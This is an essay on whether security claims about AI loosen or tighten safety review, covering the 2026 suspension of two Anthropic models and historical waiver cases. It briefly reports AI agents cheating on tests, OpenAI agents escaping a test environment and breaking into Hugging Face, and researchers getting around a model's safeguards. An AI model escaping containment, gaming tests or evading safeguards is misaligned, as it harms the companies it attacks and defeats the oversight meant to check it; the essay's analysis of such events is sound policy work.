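In late May 2026, the White House postponed the signing of an executive order on advanced AI after it had already invited AI company heads to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed an almost identical text on 2 June. The main change was to how long the government could have a powerful new model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

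*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, begins by praising American innovation and rejecting burdensome regulation. Its stated reason for government involvement is that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Much of it directs agencies to defend their own computer systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities do the same.

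Under the part on new models, officials first design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the trusted partners who will get them next. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part authorizes a compulsory licence or approval before release.

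Trump's order was a modest act by the standards of securitization theory. He named a danger but did not say that the nation's survival was at stake, and he instructed his own agencies, as presidents routinely do. The order also created a form of safety review where there had been little. It contains nothing like the Pentagon's AI memorandum of January 2026, which aimed to remove obstacles to military use of AI.

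The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency helps set the review's standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since these centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money.

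### Eighteen days without two models

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable had strong safeguards against such use and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

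The government knew about the release in advance. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that officials had helped test Fable and approved it.

Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, mentioned to White House officials during a call about something else that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models. Bessent was already handling the government's response to Mythos, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

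On 12 June, a letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons, in public and in private:

- In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.
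- An unnamed official said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the official expected this to take a few weeks.
- David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw that Amazon found. A source close to the company denied that it had refused.
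- The White House also pointed to an earlier dispute. Anthropic had given Mythos to an organization abroad that, by the White House's account, had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had withdrawn that access without any threat of export controls.

These reasons do not all support the same remedy. If the problem was a way around Fable's safeguards, cutting off foreign users would not have stopped an American criminal from using it. If the problem was Chinese access to Mythos, the government did not need to cut off every British and Canadian user of Fable.

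In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later comparison of Fable with other models. Amazon's method had led Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. This greatly weakens the case for treating Amazon's finding as an emergency, though it does not address the separate worry about who could get Mythos.

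The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often, and CAISI researchers tested it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards.

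### The parts of the process on 12 June

Jassy, whose company is a major investor in Anthropic, was the first to raise the alarm. He could warn Bessent but could not order anything, so in Floyd's terms he made a securitizing request. Lutnick, who could act, was the main securitizing actor.

Anthropic had arguably made his case easier. It had presented an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for wide release, and it advertised Fable partly by describing the abilities that its safeguards held back. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The remark is unfair to a company that had a real danger to disclose, but it is consistent with securitization theory, which predicts that a developer's warning about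 its own model will carry unusual authority and that the developer cannot control what an official does with it.

The referent object was the United States, specifically its government networks, financial system and advantage over foreign militaries. The threat was misuse by a hostile state. Officials did not mention human extinction or a model escaping control among their reasons, so the action is not evidence that warnings about either had influenced the government. Lutnick, as reporters quoted him, also did not go as far as saying that the nation might not survive.

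The enabling audience, in Balzacq's term, was only Trump and a few officials. Trump agreed to the restrictions, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, and no vote or public debate came first. Sources told Axios that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Polls on AI and extinction played no visible part in the decision.

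### An exception or ordinary export law?

The measure itself is the hardest part to classify. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously sell freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, often about sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

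Lutnick appears to have used only existing law. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and he claimed no power beyond it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer was able to sue on 23 June. The controls ended after eighteen days.

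But the letter was new in almost every other way. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Earlier letters usually concerned specific buyers, whereas this one covered all foreigners.

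It is also unclear whether the law reaches this far. When someone in Paris types a question to a model on an American server, the reply crosses the border but the model does not. Whether the company has exported anything is an open question, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a group of House members also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Lutnick bypassed a binding rule if that process applied, but not if Kessler is right.

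The June order's clause against compulsory licensing makes the letter look inconsistent, but it does not settle the matter. It means only that the order itself authorizes no licence, and it does not change the export laws.

A less flattering explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but argues that even a sound security case would have needed a proper process. Some evidence suggests that punishment was not the only motive. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government, yet it initially limited the release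 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained such reviews were not sustainable.

This was a successful securitization by Floyd's test, since Lutnick cited the threat to justify the letter. It is less clear that it passes the stricter Copenhagen test, because the claim about survival was weak and it is disputed whether a rule was broken. It is probably best described as an exceptional use of an ordinary law.

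For safety review, whether the order tightened or loosened requirements matters as much as whether it was legal. Lutnick stopped a release and allowed it again after more testing, without waiving any requirements. If officials had approved Fable before 9 June, he overrode a review that the model had passed and made the requirements stricter. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who called the order "cartoonish", thought some people worried about existential risk might even welcome it as a brake on AI development.

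In the letter of 26 June that let some organizations use Mythos again, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). There was no published standard for judging the safeguards or choosing which organizations to include. Officials who can block a model without explaining their criteria can also approve one that way.

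### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials 60 days, until the start of August, to design the voluntary framework, but they had still not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether a participating company could still share its model with other governments. He calls the result a de facto licensing system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

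The order only partly explains this secrecy. It makes the cyber tests classified, which is sensible because a published test could help developers train a model to score below the threshold. But it does not require the framework to be secret. Officials could publish who decides, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly without revealing any test questions.

The framework began as a voluntary offer but has become hard to distinguish from a requirement, because a company that remembers June will think carefully before declining to take part. Vuori would look for a change in rights and duties, and there seems to have been one, although no statute records it. Bigo's approach fits even better, since security officials now examine new models routinely, without needing to declare an emergency. That may well mean more testing than before. But as long as the framework stays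 secret, it is subject to Leicht's worry about waivers that outsiders cannot detect.

Officials have most often justified these actions with the word "cybersecurity". *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026), written as Congress considered several AI bills, warns that the word can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. The events of June illustrate this. Almost everyone favours cybersecurity, but that does not settle whether a minor flaw justifies withdrawing a product worldwide, or whether an intelligence agency should decide.

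The word also narrows what the government looks for. Under the June order, a model's cyber abilities determine whether it is a covered frontier model. Leicht observed in August that the dangers were already spreading beyond cybersecurity, as developers applied the methods they had perfected on software to the life sciences. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cyber tests might have shown that those agents were capable of the break-in, but not that they would attempt it without instructions.

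## When a security label has loosened safety review

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary used a security claim to force two AI models off the market until he was satisfied with their safeguards. Officials have also used security claims to build or field something before the usual checks were complete. Most of the older cases don't involve AI, and in some the check was an environmental study, but they show who asks for a waiver, what legal power a waiver requires and whether the rule is later restored.

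### The physicists who warned Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted most of a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. They asked for money, a supply of ore and an official to keep in touch with the physicists.

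No safety rules for reactors existed in 1939, so the letter did not lead anyone to waive one. But the hurry and secrecy of the project that followed removed checks it would otherwise have faced. In late 1942 a labour dispute delayed the building outside Chicago where Enrico Fermi planned to put the first reactor. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, let him build it under the stands of the university's football field, in the middle of the city, with no radiation shield and no cooling system. Compton did not ask the university's president, because he thought the president would have had to refuse. Fermi's calculations were right, and the experiment went safely.

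Szilard had urged other physicists to stop publishing research on fission, to keep it from the Germans. In 1940, Army intelligence refused Einstein a security clearance. After the Army took over the project, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, treated Szilard as a security risk too and tried to have him interned as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused.

In June 1945, after Germany's defeat, a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck proposed in a report that the bomb be shown to the world in an uninhabited place before it was used on Japan. In July, Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman for restraint. The scientists were divided, and a panel that included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Groves held the petition for days, and Truman seems never to have seen it. Both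 documents were secret, so the scientists who wrote them could not appeal to the public.

Atomic scientists had more success after the war, when they helped defeat a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. The new Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and soon had an expert committee to judge reactor safety, but its weapons plants stayed secret. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, partly to practise detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind learned of it in 1986.

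Szilard and Einstein lost control of their warning. But they had asked for a weapons programme, not for a safety review that the Army then set aside, and for several years they got what they wanted.

### Any law that slows the fence

Congress ordered new fencing near San Diego in 1996 and let the attorney general waive two environmental laws to get it built quickly. The last few miles still stalled, and in 2004 California's coastal regulators objected to the plan to finish them. Representative James Sensenbrenner and other Republicans argued that terrorists could use the gap. In the REAL ID Act of 2005, Congress let the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" that he thought would slow the building of barriers and roads along the border. The Senate passed the act 100 to 0 as part of a bill that also funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

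The secretary does not have to declare an emergency or show that anyone dangerous is near that stretch of border. Opponents can sue only on constitutional grounds and within 60 days. If they lose, they can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which may decline to hear the case.

In October 2007 a federal judge halted a section of fence in an Arizona conservation area because the government had probably not studied its environmental effects properly. Within weeks Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, waived the laws the judge had relied on, along with more than a dozen others, and construction resumed. The following April he waived more than 30 laws for about 470 miles of border. The department often wrote its own environmental plans for these stretches, but no court could enforce them.

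The power then went unused for nine years, until Donald Trump's officials revived it in 2017 and used it many times. In October 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's homeland security secretary, waived 26 laws for barriers in south Texas, although Biden had campaigned against the border wall.

A new law like this is one form Floyd expects an exception to take in a liberal democracy. Members of Congress made the security claim once, in 2005, and officials under four presidents have since had the power without having to repeat the claim. The environmental groups whose rules were overridden had not warned about terrorism.

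### The exception for urgent virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how a dangerous strain might arise. Around 2011, two teams made a deadly bird flu virus able to pass between mammals. After a public argument, scientists voluntarily paused such work in 2012 and 2013, according to a Congressional Research Service note. Some epidemiologists, including Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, kept warning that an escaped strain could start a pandemic.

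In the summer of 2014, government staff mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. These lapses made officials reconsider the whole field of gain-of-function research, although neither lapse involved such experiments, as the federal advisory board on biosecurity acknowledged (NSABB, 2016).

On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. A footnote allowed an exception if the head of the funding agency found the research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". In November the U.S. Government (2014) added in a question-and-answer sheet that the agency head had to make this finding in writing.

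The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. By mid-December it had let seven of them continue, five on MERS and two on influenza, and had not yet refused a request, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The number of paused projects later rose to 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The best count of exceptions comes from Francis Collins, then NIH director, who told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that ten of the 21 projects had received one, as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports. TheBlaze (2017) gives the split as five on influenza and five on MERS, so three more influenza projects must have received exceptions after the first seven.

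The exception covered nearly half the cases, so it looks more like a second rule. This was partly because the pause was too broad. It covered viruses that became more harmful to any mammal, and the MERS researchers wanted a strain that would make mice ill so that they could study the human disease. They defended this work at a public meeting and won over some sceptics. The pause also lasted more than three years, though officials had expected it to take less than one, so a scientist who lost funding in 2014 might have waited until 2017 to restart.

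Virologists, not the people who had warned about laboratory accidents, asked for the exceptions, and they cited the danger of a natural outbreak. People could use the word "pandemic" to justify both the pause and the exceptions to it.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of individual projects. A department-wide panel had to weigh a risky proposal against eight criteria before NIH could fund it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes Lipsitch, who called the new review "a small step forward". He objected to the requirement that no safer method could answer the same question. A scientist can always meet this requirement by asking whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question.

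The policies' definitions may have let more research proceed than their exceptions did. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), from the congressional watchdog GAO, found that funding agencies had to refer research for review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but had no standard for what that phrase meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a dispute over NIH-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Critics think the 2014 pause should have covered them. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later review applied, so the experiments needed no exception.

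Policy has since become stricter again. After a presidential order in May 2025, NIH (2025) ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and suspended support for the rest of such work. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the suspension is to last until the White House science office puts a new policy in place.

### Two weeks for an environmental study

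On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing, among other reasons, the electricity that "the next generation of technology" would need. He told agencies to use any emergency powers they had to approve energy projects faster, and he left wind and solar power out of his definition of energy.

In April the Interior Department offered developers a faster environmental review. An assessment that had usually taken up to a year would take about 14 days, and a full impact statement would take about 28 days instead of two years. In May it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Fifteen states sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the haste endangered their water and wildlife. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely renew most of them.

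Trump's July 2025 order on data centres used ordinary administrative tools that did not depend on the emergency. It directed agencies to find or create exemptions from detailed environmental review for projects that cost at least $500 million or needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, among others. It also presumed that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost would not trigger a review. These changes may outlast the emergency because an exemption has no expiry date.

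The push came from the president, energy producers and technology companies, including Anthropic, whose leaders often warn that AI could be catastrophic. That same month, Anthropic published a report calling for faster permits so that the United States could build enough computing power to stay ahead. A developer can consistently want strict tests for its models and lighter rules for its buildings, since a groundwater study doesn't show whether a model is safe. But faster construction means the tests have to be ready sooner.

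### "As if we were at war"

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". He told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He did not define "alignment". An AI researcher would take him to mean models that do not reliably do what people intend. In Pentagon offices the word often means coordination, and he may have meant that units should not wait for one another. The sentence ends a passage about how fast the department learns and adopts AI, so either reading is possible.

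Hegseth's instructions on testing are much clearer. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he told officials to eliminate blockers to several activities, including "test and evaluation and certification" and Authorizations to Operate, the formal approvals a computer system needs before it can run on a military network. The wording leaves some doubt about whether testing is itself a blocker or an activity that other rules hold up. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he removed most of this doubt. He described barriers to testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" and promised to blow them up. In both the instructions and the speech, he treated delay as a danger to soldiers.

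The memorandum also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". The board therefore cannot waive requirements set by Congress, such as the operational tests that major weapons programmes must complete before full production. It can waive the department's own rules, probably including the directive that requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. That directive already allowed the deputy secretary to waive the review for urgent military need. Hegseth set no end date for the board's power and did not require it to publish its decisions.

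Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Testers can do a lot in 30 days if they know what a model will be used for. Their work is harder when the model is meant for three million people at every classification level, as Hegseth planned. The early access that developers have offered the government since June could give testers a head start.

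Hegseth gave no sign that warnings about extinction had influenced him. He based his case on adversaries and dismissed earlier work on responsible AI as "utopian idealism". He also ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, refused that term in the following weeks.

### Did AI safety advocates lower the bar?

Months before the memorandum, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of weakening the standards for military systems. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In their view, these companies and organizations have invoked an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to take over decisions about how much danger is acceptable.

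Their standard comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power. Starr argued that engineers can estimate how many people a reactor is likely to kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives decide how many deaths they will tolerate. He suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people put up with in everyday life.

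Engineers still use limits of this kind. On one common scale, a protective system may fail in one to ten of every hundred emergencies at the lowest level, and in one to ten of every hundred thousand at the highest.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers have adopted this field's vocabulary without its numerical limits on risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Developers now use the term when they claim, for instance, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or stating what probability of it they would accept.

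The two researchers also object to tests of a model's general abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. A high score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether a model can help choose targets. The researchers cite Israel's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. They add that the Pentagon's task force on generative AI evaluated models' abilities before a unit for rapid experimentation replaced it.

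If this criticism is right, a safety review can weaken even when no one waives it, because officials replace a demanding test with an easier one and still call it safety. The criticism matters to anyone who wants more testing of AI, because a test of whether a model could help a terrorist is useful but can't replace a test of whether the model works in a command post.

There is less evidence for the charge against AI safety organizations. None of the paper's examples shows an official dropping a required military test because someone had warned of extinction. One of the articles it cites for the race argument, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger, mainly argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. The paper also quotes Vice President JD Vance, but he was dismissing the warnings rather than exploiting them when he said that the AI future would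 not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Khlaaf and Myers West sometimes treat existential risk and the arms race as a single argument, but most of their evidence concerns the race. Hegseth's memorandum supports that part of their case, since he used a race to justify weaker checks. Their doubts about what AI models can do date from early 2025 and have held up poorly, though a very capable model can still fail unpredictably when a soldier relies on it.

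They also describe the Cold War a little generously, as a time when the United States kept strict safety standards despite an arms race. That is fair for civilian nuclear power, at least in its later decades, but the people downwind of Hanford had no such protection.

### Plague by mail

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, for the false statements he made to get them. Congress responded with a 1996 anti-terrorism law that required laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain dangerous microbes. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The next year Congress extended the rules to everyone who kept or used the listed microbes, with inspections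 and background checks.

This became the Federal Select Agent Program, which is still in force. Politicians described the danger as terrorism, in alarmed language, and this led to stricter review under an ordinary statute. Deaths helped pass the law, as they did after the 1937 drug disaster, but here the claim was about security from the start.

The statute also limits its own exception for public health emergencies, letting the health department waive or postpone the requirements for at most 60 days. During Covid-19, officials told GAO that adding the new coronavirus to the list would have burdened the clinics and laboratories that were testing and treating patients. A 60-day waiver was far too short for that pandemic, so officials had a reason to leave the virus off the list, and some risky research on it could then proceed without the programme's oversight.

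### Whose warning was it?

These cases can't show how often security claims loosen safety review, because all but the last were chosen as actual or alleged examples of it. They are more useful for comparing how it happened.

| Case | Who made the security claim | What gave way | Has it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from 1939 | Physicists, then the Army | Outside scrutiny of a dangerous project | Fairly soon for civilian reactors, decades later for weapons plants |
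| Border barriers, from 2005 | Members of Congress, then the homeland security secretary | Any law the secretary names | Not for barriers already built |
| Virus research, 2014–2017 | Virologists and the head of the funding agency | A funding pause, for ten of 21 projects | Yes, as a review of each project |
| Energy and data centres, from 2025 | The president, with industry support | Lengthy environmental studies | Partly depends on ending the emergency |
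| Military AI, from January 2026 | The secretary of war | Checks that no statute requires | No end date |
| Select agents, from 1996 | Congress and law enforcement | Nothing, and the rules became stricter | Does not apply |

In these cases, officials never waived a safety review by citing a warning from the people who wanted that review. The atomic scientists came closest, but they had wanted a bomb. In the other cases, the people who wanted checks and the people who invoked security were mostly different people with different fears. For example, biologists worried about an escaped virus while virologists worried about a natural one, and conservationists worried about a river while members of Congress worried about terrorists.

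The effect of a security claim on safety review seems to have depended more on the source of danger it identified than on how frightening it was. When Congress decided that laboratories holding plague were dangerous, it regulated the laboratories. When officials saw the fence, the bomb or the military model as protection against somebody else, they came to see the review as an obstacle to safety. Some people saw the virus experiments as a source of danger while others saw them as protection, and the document that paused the experiments also included an exception.

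Within one year, the same government has treated AI as both a protection and a danger. Hegseth saw the newest models as protection and gave his staff 30 days to deploy them. Five months later, the commerce secretary considered two of the newest models dangerous and cut off everyone's access to them.

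## Does warning of catastrophe lead to waived safety review?

In 1995 Wæver compared pressing a ruling elite to accept unwanted change to "a game in which one's opponent can change the rules at any time". He cited Thomas Hobbes, who held that whoever must keep the peace must also have the right to judge what endangers it and how to respond. Wæver thought rulers could easily use this right for their own ends, and he saw no easy way to prevent it.

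Advocates of AI safety review face the same kind of opponent. They can try to convince a president that AI puts survival at stake, but the president then decides what exactly the danger is and what to do about it. The worry that this could cost them the reviews they wanted can be set out in five premises:

1. Advocates present AI as a threat to survival.
2. People in power accept that AI puts survival at stake.
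3. Their acceptance moves decisions about AI to bodies that can act outside normal rules.
4. Those bodies can redefine the threat, from AI itself to a rival who builds it first.
5. Review then looks like a dangerous delay, and somebody waives it.

Advocates do issue such warnings, but four more things have to happen before a review is waived. If each had a two-in-three chance of following from the one before, warnings would lead to a waiver about one time in five. These odds are invented, but they show how someone could find every step plausible and still expect the whole sequence to be unusual. Officials also waive reviews for reasons unrelated to advocates, so anyone who blames the warnings has to show that waivers are more likely with them than without them.

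### A prediction that may have helped itself come true

In March 2025, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* explained how talk alone might put AI under the control of security agencies. He used "securitization" in the looser sense of this transfer of control. Aschenbrenner and other prominent writers were treating the transfer as certain, and so did *Superintelligence Strategy*. Leicht thought policy groups would hear this and rewrite their proposals to suit it, until hardly anyone was asking whether the transfer was a good idea. He joked, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Britain had renamed its own a month earlier.

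He also asked who gained from the prediction of a government takeover. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence firms could win contracts that would support them for years. Safety advocates, the only group he named that was asking for safety review, might hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product would agree to make a strategic one safer. He suspected that other people predicted a takeover mainly to say that AI would be a very big deal.

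Leicht doubted that the transfer was coming soon, but some of his reasons are weaker now. He noted that defence contracts for AI were small and that Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely as a civilian project. By January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their release. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president called that June for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies.

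Leicht had also thought that progress on general-purpose models mattered much less to armies than to the economy. Anthropic's general-purpose model Mythos then proved so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk.

Leicht's point about money has held up better. The government had little reason to take over AI development because private investors were already paying for it, and they still are. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts Anthropic's value when it went public at $1.5 trillion. Leicht was also partly right that Trump's allies in the technology industry would resist government control. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a brief interest in licensing the most powerful models, which ended in the mild order of 2 June. But ten days later the commerce secretary restricted two models.

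Leicht had acknowledged that an external shock could overcome all these barriers, and Mythos seems to have been that shock. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's new interest in testing to what the model could do. This counts somewhat against his theory. Years of predictions may have prepared officials to see a powerful model as a security matter, but they did not act until the model arrived.

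### What advocates actually ask for

Many people who warn about AI risk want ordinary laws. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a statement about AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls this behaviour alarming and a "warning shot". The sponsors are defending statutes, which belong to ordinary politics rather than emergency rule.

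Others do want the government to use exceptional power. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* dismisses open letters that ask AI companies to pause, arguing that the profit motive makes it impossible for them to stop. It argues that the president could reasonably declare a national emergency and use war powers to take "just enough control" of the companies. It models this proposal on an earlier appeal to President Roosevelt, though Szilard, who made such an appeal in 1939, lost control over how his warning was used.

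Senator Bernie Sanders is harder to classify. On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders was asking Congress to pass his bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has been stuck in a Senate committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

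Defenders of the argument can reply that the speaker's preferred remedy doesn't matter much, because other people can repeat the warning without it. For example, a president could agree with Sanders that AI is a national emergency but decide that the emergency is a shortage of data centres. Trump's energy emergency of January 2025 came close to this, but he declared it almost two years before Sanders's speech, so he did not need Sanders to suggest the idea.

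### A president who calls it a hoax

The argument is weakest in its claim that people in power accept the warnings. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026, during a week of public warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, Trump put human extinction among the "things that won't happen". Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that he called such fears a "hoax".

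*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes attacks by leading Trump administration figures on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many AI safety advocates come. In the Copenhagen School's terms, they were attacking the standing of the people giving the warnings with their audience. A warning that failed because the audience rejected the speakers can't have moved any decisions to an emergency body.

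Trump is not the only person in power, and his own administration was split over whether to rein AI in. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois accepts the warning, writing in *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026) that elected leaders cannot look away when the people closest to the technology say time is running out. But he wants guardrails, which he compares to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Officials who believe the warning have mostly wanted more review, which is a problem for the argument that belief will lead to less.

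A subtler reply is that officials can accept half of the warning. After hearing for years that AI could overpower humanity, they may not believe it will escape control but still conclude that whoever owns it will dominate everyone else. That belief is enough to make a race look like a matter of survival, and the advocates would have contributed to it without convincing anyone of their main point. This is possible, but AI companies also tell officials that their products will transform the world, and they have far more money to spend on saying so. It would be hard to show that the advocates' warnings made the difference.

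### Emergency powers before an emergency

In October 2026, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier described one likely result if officials accept the warning in full. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fears of catastrophic or existential risk from AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened.

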